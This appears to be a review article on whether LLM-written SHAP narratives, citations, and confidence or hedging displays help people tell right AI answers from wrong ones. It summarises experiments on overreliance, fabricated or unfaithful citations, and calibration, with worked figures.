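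A similar test for a loan model would ask people to rate their understanding after using the interface, explain how the model would treat a new applicant, and then rate themselves again. He and colleagues did not run this test but inferred the illusion from three other results: greater reliance on wrong predictions, a correlation between perceived understanding and overreliance, and lower scores among the LLM agent's users on a measure of how well they understood the features.

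That measure compared the three features people said had most influenced their own decisions with the features that had the highest SHAP values, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. A general inclination to trust technology could also explain the correlation, since people who had it gave higher ratings for understanding and relied on the AI more. After an hour of questions and explanations, some participants may also have been tired, or may have assumed that a system that offered so much was probably right.

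The interfaces increased reliance on wrong predictions. The illusion is a reasonable hypothesis for why this happened, but the data don't establish it.

### Texts about the wrong prediction

If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, then one with no useful content, which researchers call a placebo explanation, should work as well as a real one. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. For small requests, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one.

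Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included a placebo in a series of five experiments on SHAP narratives. However, the participants who judged the predictions were two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The same LLMs had also written the narratives.

The predictions were forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, based mainly on its use in the previous seven weeks. The judges always saw the forecast and the input features. In the comparisons below, they also saw the SHAP values, either with or without a narrative. Across the five experiments, they made 2,730 judgments:

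| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if three inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new forecast's error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize forecasts from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
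| Recognize forecasts from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant, although the experiments were too small to rule out modest benefits. For the placebo, Lukassen and colleagues gave the judges a narrative about a different week. The judges were then right 45.8% of the time, about as often as with the real narrative or with no narrative.

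The judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the placebo experiment, the average was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence and that the presence of text matters more than its content. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the other experiments average confidence was not significantly higher with the narratives than with the same data alone.

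The last two rows of the table come from one experiment on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the forecasting model's training data. The researchers altered the household's past electricity use so that it looked too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then had the LLMs write narratives about the resulting forecasts. The narratives accurately described how the model had used the false figures but presented those figures as sensible, and the judges then noticed half as many of the unreliable forecasts.

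A lower threshold for accepting forecasts fits the figures better than a reduced ability to flag unreliable ones, which is how Lukassen and colleagues describe this result. With narratives, the judges accepted more of the good forecasts (98.3% instead of 95.0%) and more of the bad ones (85% instead of 70%). Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed, with a d′ calculated from these averages of 1.12 without narratives and 1.08 with them. If only 5% of forecasts came from distorted inputs, the narratives would raise the share of correct judgments from about 92% to 94%. They would still do harm if missing a distorted input were much worse than a false alarm.

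We don't know how far these results apply to people. People may be more easily swayed by fluent text than LLMs are, as Lukassen and colleagues suspect, but they also have more to gain from it. An LLM can read a table of SHAP values without help, so a narrative that restates the table adds little. But only a third of people in Martens and colleagues' survey could pick the right summary from a SHAP chart. The experiments are a useful warning about distorted inputs, but they can't show that narratives fail to help readers who wouldn't have understood the numbers. Lukassen and colleagues call studies with people the necessary next step.

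### Does a conversational style raise trust by itself?

The LLM agent in the loan experiment differed from the menu chatbots in several ways, including how freely people could ask questions. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested the effect of conversational style separately, in an experiment on health advice that did not involve SHAP. The 477 participants were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

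People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style seems to keep this assumption from coming to mind.

The experiment also varied how people could check the information. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had no such option. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University account, the warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half did so when they had the option. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious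 from the start, which makes the result for the optional button harder to interpret.

Everyone in this experiment received false information, so the results can't show whether checking helped people tell true from false, or whether a conversational style would raise trust in true answers as much. In a related study, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warm style made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some participants always used the tools and others never did.

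This is a reason to keep the style plain when a system explains SHAP values. A friendly reply and a dry one can contain the same scores, and any extra trust users then place in the friendly one is unrelated to the prediction.

### What would count as success?

The answer depends on what the user is trying to do. A developer looking for faults in a model needs correct answers to questions about it, and TalkToModel did much better than the dashboard at providing them. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which features counted against them, so they can correct a mistake or change something before applying again. An accurate story can help with this, but one that wrongly describes a tenant as a homeowner might lead the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

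A loan officer deciding whether to accept a prediction needs an explanation that not only describes the model accurately but also helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. The LLM's narrative should help them do this better than the prediction alone and better than an ordinary chart, because otherwise the LLM may not be adding anything. A placebo group that reads texts about other applicants would show whether the narrative's content matters.

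Some of the wrong predictions in such a test should come from strange or faulty inputs. People using the system should also do better than if they always followed the predictive model, which no group did in the loan experiment.

SHAP values may be the wrong basis for helping users decide which predictions to trust, however well an LLM describes them, because they don't directly show whether a prediction is right. An officer could learn more from a warning that an application is unlike any in the training data, or that the model has often been wrong about similar applicants. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing the first kind of warning separately, before the narrative, so that fluent prose doesn't obscure it.

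## Do citations and sources give better grounds for trust?

Citations can give readers evidence from outside the model, which a narrative about SHAP values does not. That evidence helps only if the links are sound and readers look at them, and recent measurements give reason to doubt both.

### How a citation gets attached

*Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) distinguishes three ways of producing citations. In the simplest, the model writes references from memory, like the rest of its answer, and often makes them up.

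In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents before the model answers and puts the best matches into the prompt. The model then adds a numbered marker to each sentence of its answer to show which document supplied the information. But the model generates the marker in the same way as the sentence, so the marker can point to the wrong document. The model may also draw on what it learned in training, even when the documents contradict it.

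The third method is to finish the answer and then search for documents that match it. These documents can support the answer but can't have influenced it.

Some of a chatbot's citations may not come from its web searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 cited 18.6% of the pages its searches returned, and that 93.8% of its citations came from those searches. The other 6% or so came from somewhere else.

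### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Suppose a chatbot gives October 5 as the voter registration deadline and links to a county website. The citation can fail in three ways:

| Question | Example of a failure | What the reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The chatbot made up the web address | The link doesn't open |
| Does it support the claim? | The page lists opening hours but no deadline | The date is missing, if the reader looks for it |
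| Did the model use it? | The model remembered the date from training and then cited a page that agrees | Nothing, because the page does give the date |

Even a citation that passes all three tests can mislead, since the county's page may be out of date.

Invented links are still common. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the links given by leading commercial models and deep research agents, which are systems that search many pages and write a long report, are made up. According to the paper, tests of whether sources support claims usually assume that the links work. If a chatbot invents 10% of its links and 90% of the rest support its claims, only 81% of all its links support its claims.

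On one such test, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, which used 100 tasks from real use of the search engine Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that they were better at providing working links and relevant pages than at citing pages that supported their claims. As the models searched more, support got worse, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed stable. A long list of working, relevant links is therefore weak evidence that the sources support the claims.

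Oumi, an AI startup, tested the AI Overviews that Google displays above its search results. The overviews were accurate about nine times out of ten, according to a New York Times article in the Miami Herald. But The Decoder reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% when it used Gemini 3, although accuracy had improved. Oumi used language models to judge both accuracy and support, and corrected the results using a hand-checked estimate of how often those judgments were right.

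Given these figures, a reader who finds that the links don't fully support an answer has only weak evidence that it is wrong. Out of 100 answers, about 90 would be right, and the links would fail to fully support about 50 of those. Even if the links fully supported none of the ten wrong answers, about 50 of the 60 answers without full support, or 83%, would still be right. But if the reader does find support, that is good evidence for the answer.

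Chatbots that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (84.7% of the time) but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources 97.8% of the time and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. With only six chatbots, the test could not have detected a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

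### Did the model use the source?

A model can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page to produce the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. To test for it, the researchers copied a statement from a model's answer into an unrelated document and ran the model again. The model cited the unrelated document for that statement in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%.

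*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

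The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Overall, the agents' citations were no more faithful, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

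These percentages measure how easily matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. They don't show how many of the original citations were unfaithful, because the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. ContextCite tests more directly whether the model used a passage, by removing it and measuring the effect on the answer.

Whether the model used the source it cites matters to a reader mainly when sources disagree. If a model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees, it may find one even when the answer is wrong, and the reader won't see the pages that contradict the answer.

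### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found these citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. Some participants instead saw random links taken from other people's questions.

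Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. Ding and colleagues state that even random citations increased trust, but these estimates imply a net gain of only 0.13 points, which is small given that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

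Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, where checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People who checked tended to trust the answer less. When they checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have exposed the bad links, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. Seeing a random link had no measurable effect on people's trust in later answers.

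*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which showed real AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Links increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it with a friend, and the increase was the same when the links were broken or made up as when they were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. The effect of links on trust was significant for three of the nine questions.

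People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links encouraged some checking. Since the text of the answers stayed the same, the experiment shows that people missed or ignored a warning sign, not that bad links made them believe false answers. Neither experiment compared trust in right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether citations help people trust the right answers more than the wrong ones.

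### How often do people look?

The best evidence from everyday use is the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session more often after a page with an AI Overview (26% of visits) than after a page without one (16%).

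The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of search, but that doesn't prove AI Overviews caused them. The researchers collected the search pages in April, after the visits, and recorded no more than three sources for each AI Overview, so they may have missed some clicks. Many people who don't click don't need to, because they asked about something trivial or already knew enough to judge the answer.

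People check references more often in experiments, though still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

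*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether a different layout of sources would help. In the study, 394 people used a chatbot to research and write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in a list that opened with a click, on cards that appeared when they hovered the mouse, in a list below the answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text.

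People moved the mouse over source cards about 25 times on average when the cards were always visible, and about four or five times in the other two layouts. But they clicked on the sources less than once on average in every layout, even though they had been asked for credible and accurate information. Clicks were rarest with the pop-up cards, perhaps because people got enough information from the title and excerpt on the card. Reading the excerpt is a way to check the claim if it contains the evidence, but an excerpt that shows only that a respectable website has a page on the subject may reassure people without helping them judge whether the claim is true.

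### When do sources do more good than harm?

Sources let careful readers catch errors but may also reassure readers who don't check. A simple formula shows how the balance depends on the number who check. Let *F* be the share of wrong answers that people accept without sources, *r* the increase among people who see sources but don't check them, *C* the share that people accept after checking, and *k* the share of people who check. Then

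wrong answers accepted with sources = (1 − *k*)(*F* + *r*) + *kC*

and sources reduce overreliance only if

*k* > *r* ÷ (*F* + *r* − *C*)

Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers without sources, 75% if they see sources but don't check them, and 30% if they check them. Sources then help only if more than 11% of people check them. If 1% check, as in the Pew data, people accept about 75% of wrong answers, more than they would without sources. If 20% check, they accept 66%.

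The result also depends on how well people check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on sources still accepted 63% of wrong answers. With that figure in place of 30%, sources would help only if more than 42% of people checked.

The most uncertain number is *r*. Studies by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral found that citations raise trust ratings, but neither measured whether people accepted more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues measured this and found that sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, even though most participants never clicked on a source. The reassuring effect may therefore be small, or visible links may make some people think harder about an answer even if they don't open them.

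### Telling people what is missing

Most chatbots present a poorly supported answer in the same way as a well-supported one. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested what happens when the system points out the difference. They showed people pairs of responses to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One response drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory. Participants then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation:

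| Explanation | With the better response | With the weaker response | Switches from weaker to better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | A notice that the response has no traceable origin | 23 of 100 |
| Factual grounding | Passages linked to individual statements | A notice that sources can't confirm its claims | 27 of 100 |
| Information coverage | A note that it covers several aspects | A note naming a topic it may have missed | 19 of 100 |

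Participants chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 of 300 with them. That is a large improvement, but the explanations were always truthful and came close to identifying the worse response. To give such explanations, a chatbot would first have to detect its own unsupported claims, which is the hard part. The better response was designed to have better sources and coverage, and the weaker one was not necessarily false.

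The study also had only 21 participants, six of whom made 60% of the comparisons. Some participants ignored sources when the question was a matter of opinion, and others preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### Linking claims to evidence

PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a tool for answering questions about scientific papers, applies the same idea in more detail. It uses an LLM to split both the papers and the chatbot's answer into individual claims. It then matches them, so that readers can see which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims the answer leaves out.

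The researchers tested it with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who each edited two drafts by an LLM about four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft they used PaperTrail, and for the other a chatbot that linked its sentences to passages in the papers. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft each person changed:

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

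A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. (The calculation ignores common words such as "the".)

| Average score | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the LLM significantly less with PaperTrail and found the tool significantly harder to use, but they edited the drafts about as much as before. Many blamed a lack of time, since the researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that learning the new interface distracted participants from editing.

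The way the researchers measured reliance may be another reason. PaperTrail marked unsupported claims in the chatbot's answers, but the researchers counted edits to a separate draft participants received at the start. Participants could have become more careful about the chatbot's answers without changing the draft. The edit count could also be the same for someone who corrected a serious error and someone who missed it and reworded a sentence. The experiment shows that stated trust can fall without a change in how much people edit, but not whether PaperTrail helped them find mistakes.

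### Which features have evidence behind them?

There is a good argument for quoting the relevant passage. Batista and colleagues point out that a link to a whole document may force people to read all of it, while a quotation lets them check only a sentence or a paragraph. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. The successful explanations in Łajewska and Balog's study included supporting passages, but these always appeared in contrast to a notice about the weaker response, so the benefit may have come from the notice. None of these experiments compared a quotation with a plain link and measured how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

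The evidence for linking each claim to its own source is mixed. People switched to the better response more often with such links than with a general list of passages, but the difference was only four in 100, and the two groups of comparisons used different questions. PaperTrail's more detailed links made people more cautious but did not change how much they edited.

Keeping sources visible beside the text gets people to look at them, but its effect on judgment is less clear. In He and Liu's first experiment, people who saw the sidebar shifted more towards agreeing with the claims about their topic than people who saw no sources. They may have learned from the evidence, or the display may have been more persuasive. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared the four layouts again with 372 people, who had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The layout did not significantly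 affect trust. The sidebar was linked to better use of sources when the chatbot provided many citations, and worse use when it provided few. For combining information from several sources, the sidebar was estimated to do better than the click-to-open list above about 22 citations, slightly below the average of 26 that participants saw. An LLM scored the essays for critical thinking, but not for whether people had rejected false claims.

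Putting sources before the answer is the layout with the least evidence. Ouyang and Narechania found that two of the nine chatbots they examined did this, but did not test its effect. One layout in He and Liu's experiments had a sources button above the answer, but the sources stayed hidden until people clicked it. Showing the source passages first might encourage people to form their own view before reading the chatbot's conclusion. Researchers could test this by showing people the same passages either before or after an answer, and counting how many right and wrong answers they accept in each case.

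## Does showing the model's confidence help?

Citations help readers catch wrong answers only if readers check the sources, and most people don't. Readers can see a confidence figure without clicking anything. The figure can also be lower when the answer is wrong, whereas the written explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment seemed equally good for right and wrong answers.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

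Researchers have four main ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The most direct uses token probabilities. An LLM calculates a probability for every token it could write next, so for a multiple-choice question researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and scale them to add up to 1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.42, B 0.21, C 0.05 and D 0.02, its confidence in A is 0.42 ÷ 0.70, or 60%.

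Open questions are harder, because "October 5" and "the fifth of October" are the same answer but split the probability between them. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used the letter method for multiple-choice questions and the true-or-false method for short answers.

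Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, groups the answers by meaning before comparing them. In its simplest version,

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*g*) log *p*(*g*)

where *p*(*g*) is the share of answers in group *g*. Suppose a chatbot gives a registration deadline ten times. Seven answers mean October 5, two mean September 28, and one means October 15. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

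Users can also ask any chatbot how sure it is, but it generates the figure the same way as the rest of its text. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that this stated confidence is less accurate than token probabilities.

Finally, researchers can train a separate program to predict which statements are right, either a probe that reads the model's internal activity or a checker that uses other signals. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a program on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 responses. An LLM with web search had labeled each piece as supported or unsupported, and the program learned to predict these labels from signals recorded while the model was writing.

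All of these estimates can be high when the answer is wrong. If a chatbot relies on a county web page with an outdated deadline, it may give the wrong date with high probability, repeat it ten times out of ten and state that it is certain. A trained program that uses only the chatbot's internal signals may miss the error too. A checker would have to consult another source to catch it.

### Calibration of the model

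A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gives one of two confidence levels each time:

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence:

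ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The chatbot is overconfident in the top band and calibrated in the other.

Calibration affects which answers a user should accept. If accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the user should accept only answers with more than an 80% chance of being right. The answers marked 90% appear to meet that threshold, but only 80% of them are right, so accepting them brings no gain on average.

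As with people's trust, good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. This chatbot is right 72% of the time overall, so its ECE would be 0 if it marked every answer "72% confident". Researchers measure discrimination separately with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. In the original example it is 0.62.

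Steyvers and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.15 for PaLM 2 and 0.14 for GPT-4o mini, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. They deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on short trivia answers.

Those models are now several generations old, so their figures do not show how well calibrated current chatbots are. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time is still overconfident if it reports 98% confidence. Training can also make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into an assistant, and less closely afterwards.

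### The gap between models and their readers

Chatbots don't normally display these estimates, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers do this. In the first of two main experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with the LLM's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers could then compare the readers' confidence with the model's own.

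In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers assigned this wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. They then simulated a chatbot with honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "sure" above that. The table compares the model's confidence with readers' confidence in each case:

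| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: the model itself | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: the model itself | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Wording the explanations to match the model's confidence closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap in AUC between the readers and the models' probabilities.

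The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, which is lower than the 0.69 from the chosen cut-offs but still higher than the 0.59 with ordinary explanations.

When the researchers asked the LLM to explain why it was not sure, the content of the explanation sometimes changed along with the tone. For one question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation named a different, wrong option as the correct one. A further experiment with 81 people avoided much of this problem by having the LLM rewrite its original explanation in a more or less confident tone. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2.

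The second experiment also varied length. Participants saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of confidence (about nine words). The longer the text, the more confident they were that the answer was right. But longer text did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a shortcut, and suggest that training on human preferences may have encouraged the problem.

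For the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer themselves. They chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the LLM's 39%. Matched wording made them better at recognizing doubtful answers but didn't improve their choices, because they didn't know the right ones. A chatbot user could look the answer up or put off the decision, so recognizing doubtful answers may be more useful in practice than it was in this experiment.

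### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most participants saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

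The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted, with d′ calculated from these averages:

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| General hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |

First-person hedges significantly raised participants' overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. The increase to 67.9% with general hedges was not significant. People who had no AI answers did best, at 74.2%. Nearly all of them searched the internet, compared with about a fifth of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

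The hedges improved discrimination even though they were random, and the results within the first-person group suggest how this could happen. Participants accepted 92.9% of right answers and 56.4% of wrong ones when there was no hedge, and 89.2% and 48.0% when there was, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 in both cases. A hedge made people more reluctant to accept that answer, right or wrong, but seeing hedges on some answers may have made them more careful with all of them.

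Participants' own reports partly support this. Those in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But Kim, Liao and colleagues found no significant difference in searching between the groups as a whole, and they did not plan the separate analysis of right and wrong answers in advance.

First-person hedges also lowered people's stated willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although general hedges did not. A developer that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has some reason to prefer general hedges, even though they are less effective.

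### The 2026 study of factuality indicators

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied two kinds of what they call factuality indicators, confidence displays and sources. They began by interviewing eight people aged 16 to 29 who used AI regularly. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the response that was accurate, or how closely the response followed its source. One person believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

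The researchers then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Nearly 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

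In the experiment, 5,151 adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and one wrong version advised watering the snake plant every day. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw source icons, a label or speech bubble giving high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

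High-confidence displays raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. People also rated right answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Trust ratings were slightly higher with confidence labels or source icons than with percentages, but often no higher than with no indicator.

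Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust in the chatbot again. The differences in trust between indicators disappeared, while the difference between right and wrong answers became very large. This would be expected even with an excellent indicator, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need an estimate. The finding shows that accuracy affects people's final opinion of a chatbot far more than the display does, but it doesn't show that indicators fail to help before people know the truth.

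Confidence did affect how people reacted to the news. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues report that confident errors were particularly damaging, and they suggest that displays should err on the side of caution. They also suggest that confidence displays worked less well for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level in their analysis of accuracy ratings.

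The researchers varied the displayed confidence independently of whether the answer was right, as Kim, Liao and colleagues had done with hedges. This isolates people's reaction to the display, but it cannot show how much a reliable display would help. Participants also had no decision to make after reading the screenshot, so they had little reason to pay attention to the indicator.

### Marking the doubtful parts

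A single confidence score is less useful for a long response in which most statements are right and a few are wrong. An alternative is to highlight individual phrases. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, participants preferred a design that colored every phrase according to how likely it was to be true. People who had first rated the response as highly accurate, despite several errors, trusted it less after seeing the errors marked in color. The researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the experiment did not test whether software can produce scores that good.

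Hyo Jin Do, one of those researchers, and various colleagues published two more papers in 2025. Warren and colleagues report that in *Highlight All the Phrases*, highlighting made responses easier to check and raised people's trust. In *Hide or Highlight*, removing false statements could also raise trust. Some of that extra trust is deserved, since the remaining text has fewer errors, but readers can't check statements the system has removed. Bo and colleagues, who measured people's decisions, found that highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

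What a tool highlights also matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2025), programmers finished tasks faster when a tool highlighted the code they were most likely to need to edit. A token with a low probability may not need editing, because its probability may be low only because there are many good ways to write the same line.

Mei and colleagues extended this idea with U-Lens, which ranks the most doubtful parts of a response, whether single words, whole sentences or relations between events. For each part, it describes what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. In a biography, for instance, it might flag the location of a law firm and suggest a web search.

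Eighteen people checked one long response with U-Lens and another with simpler labels. The labels, based on the same trained program as U-Lens, marked each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could make only five checks per response before passing it on to an imaginary teammate.

| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
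| Correct judgments about the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

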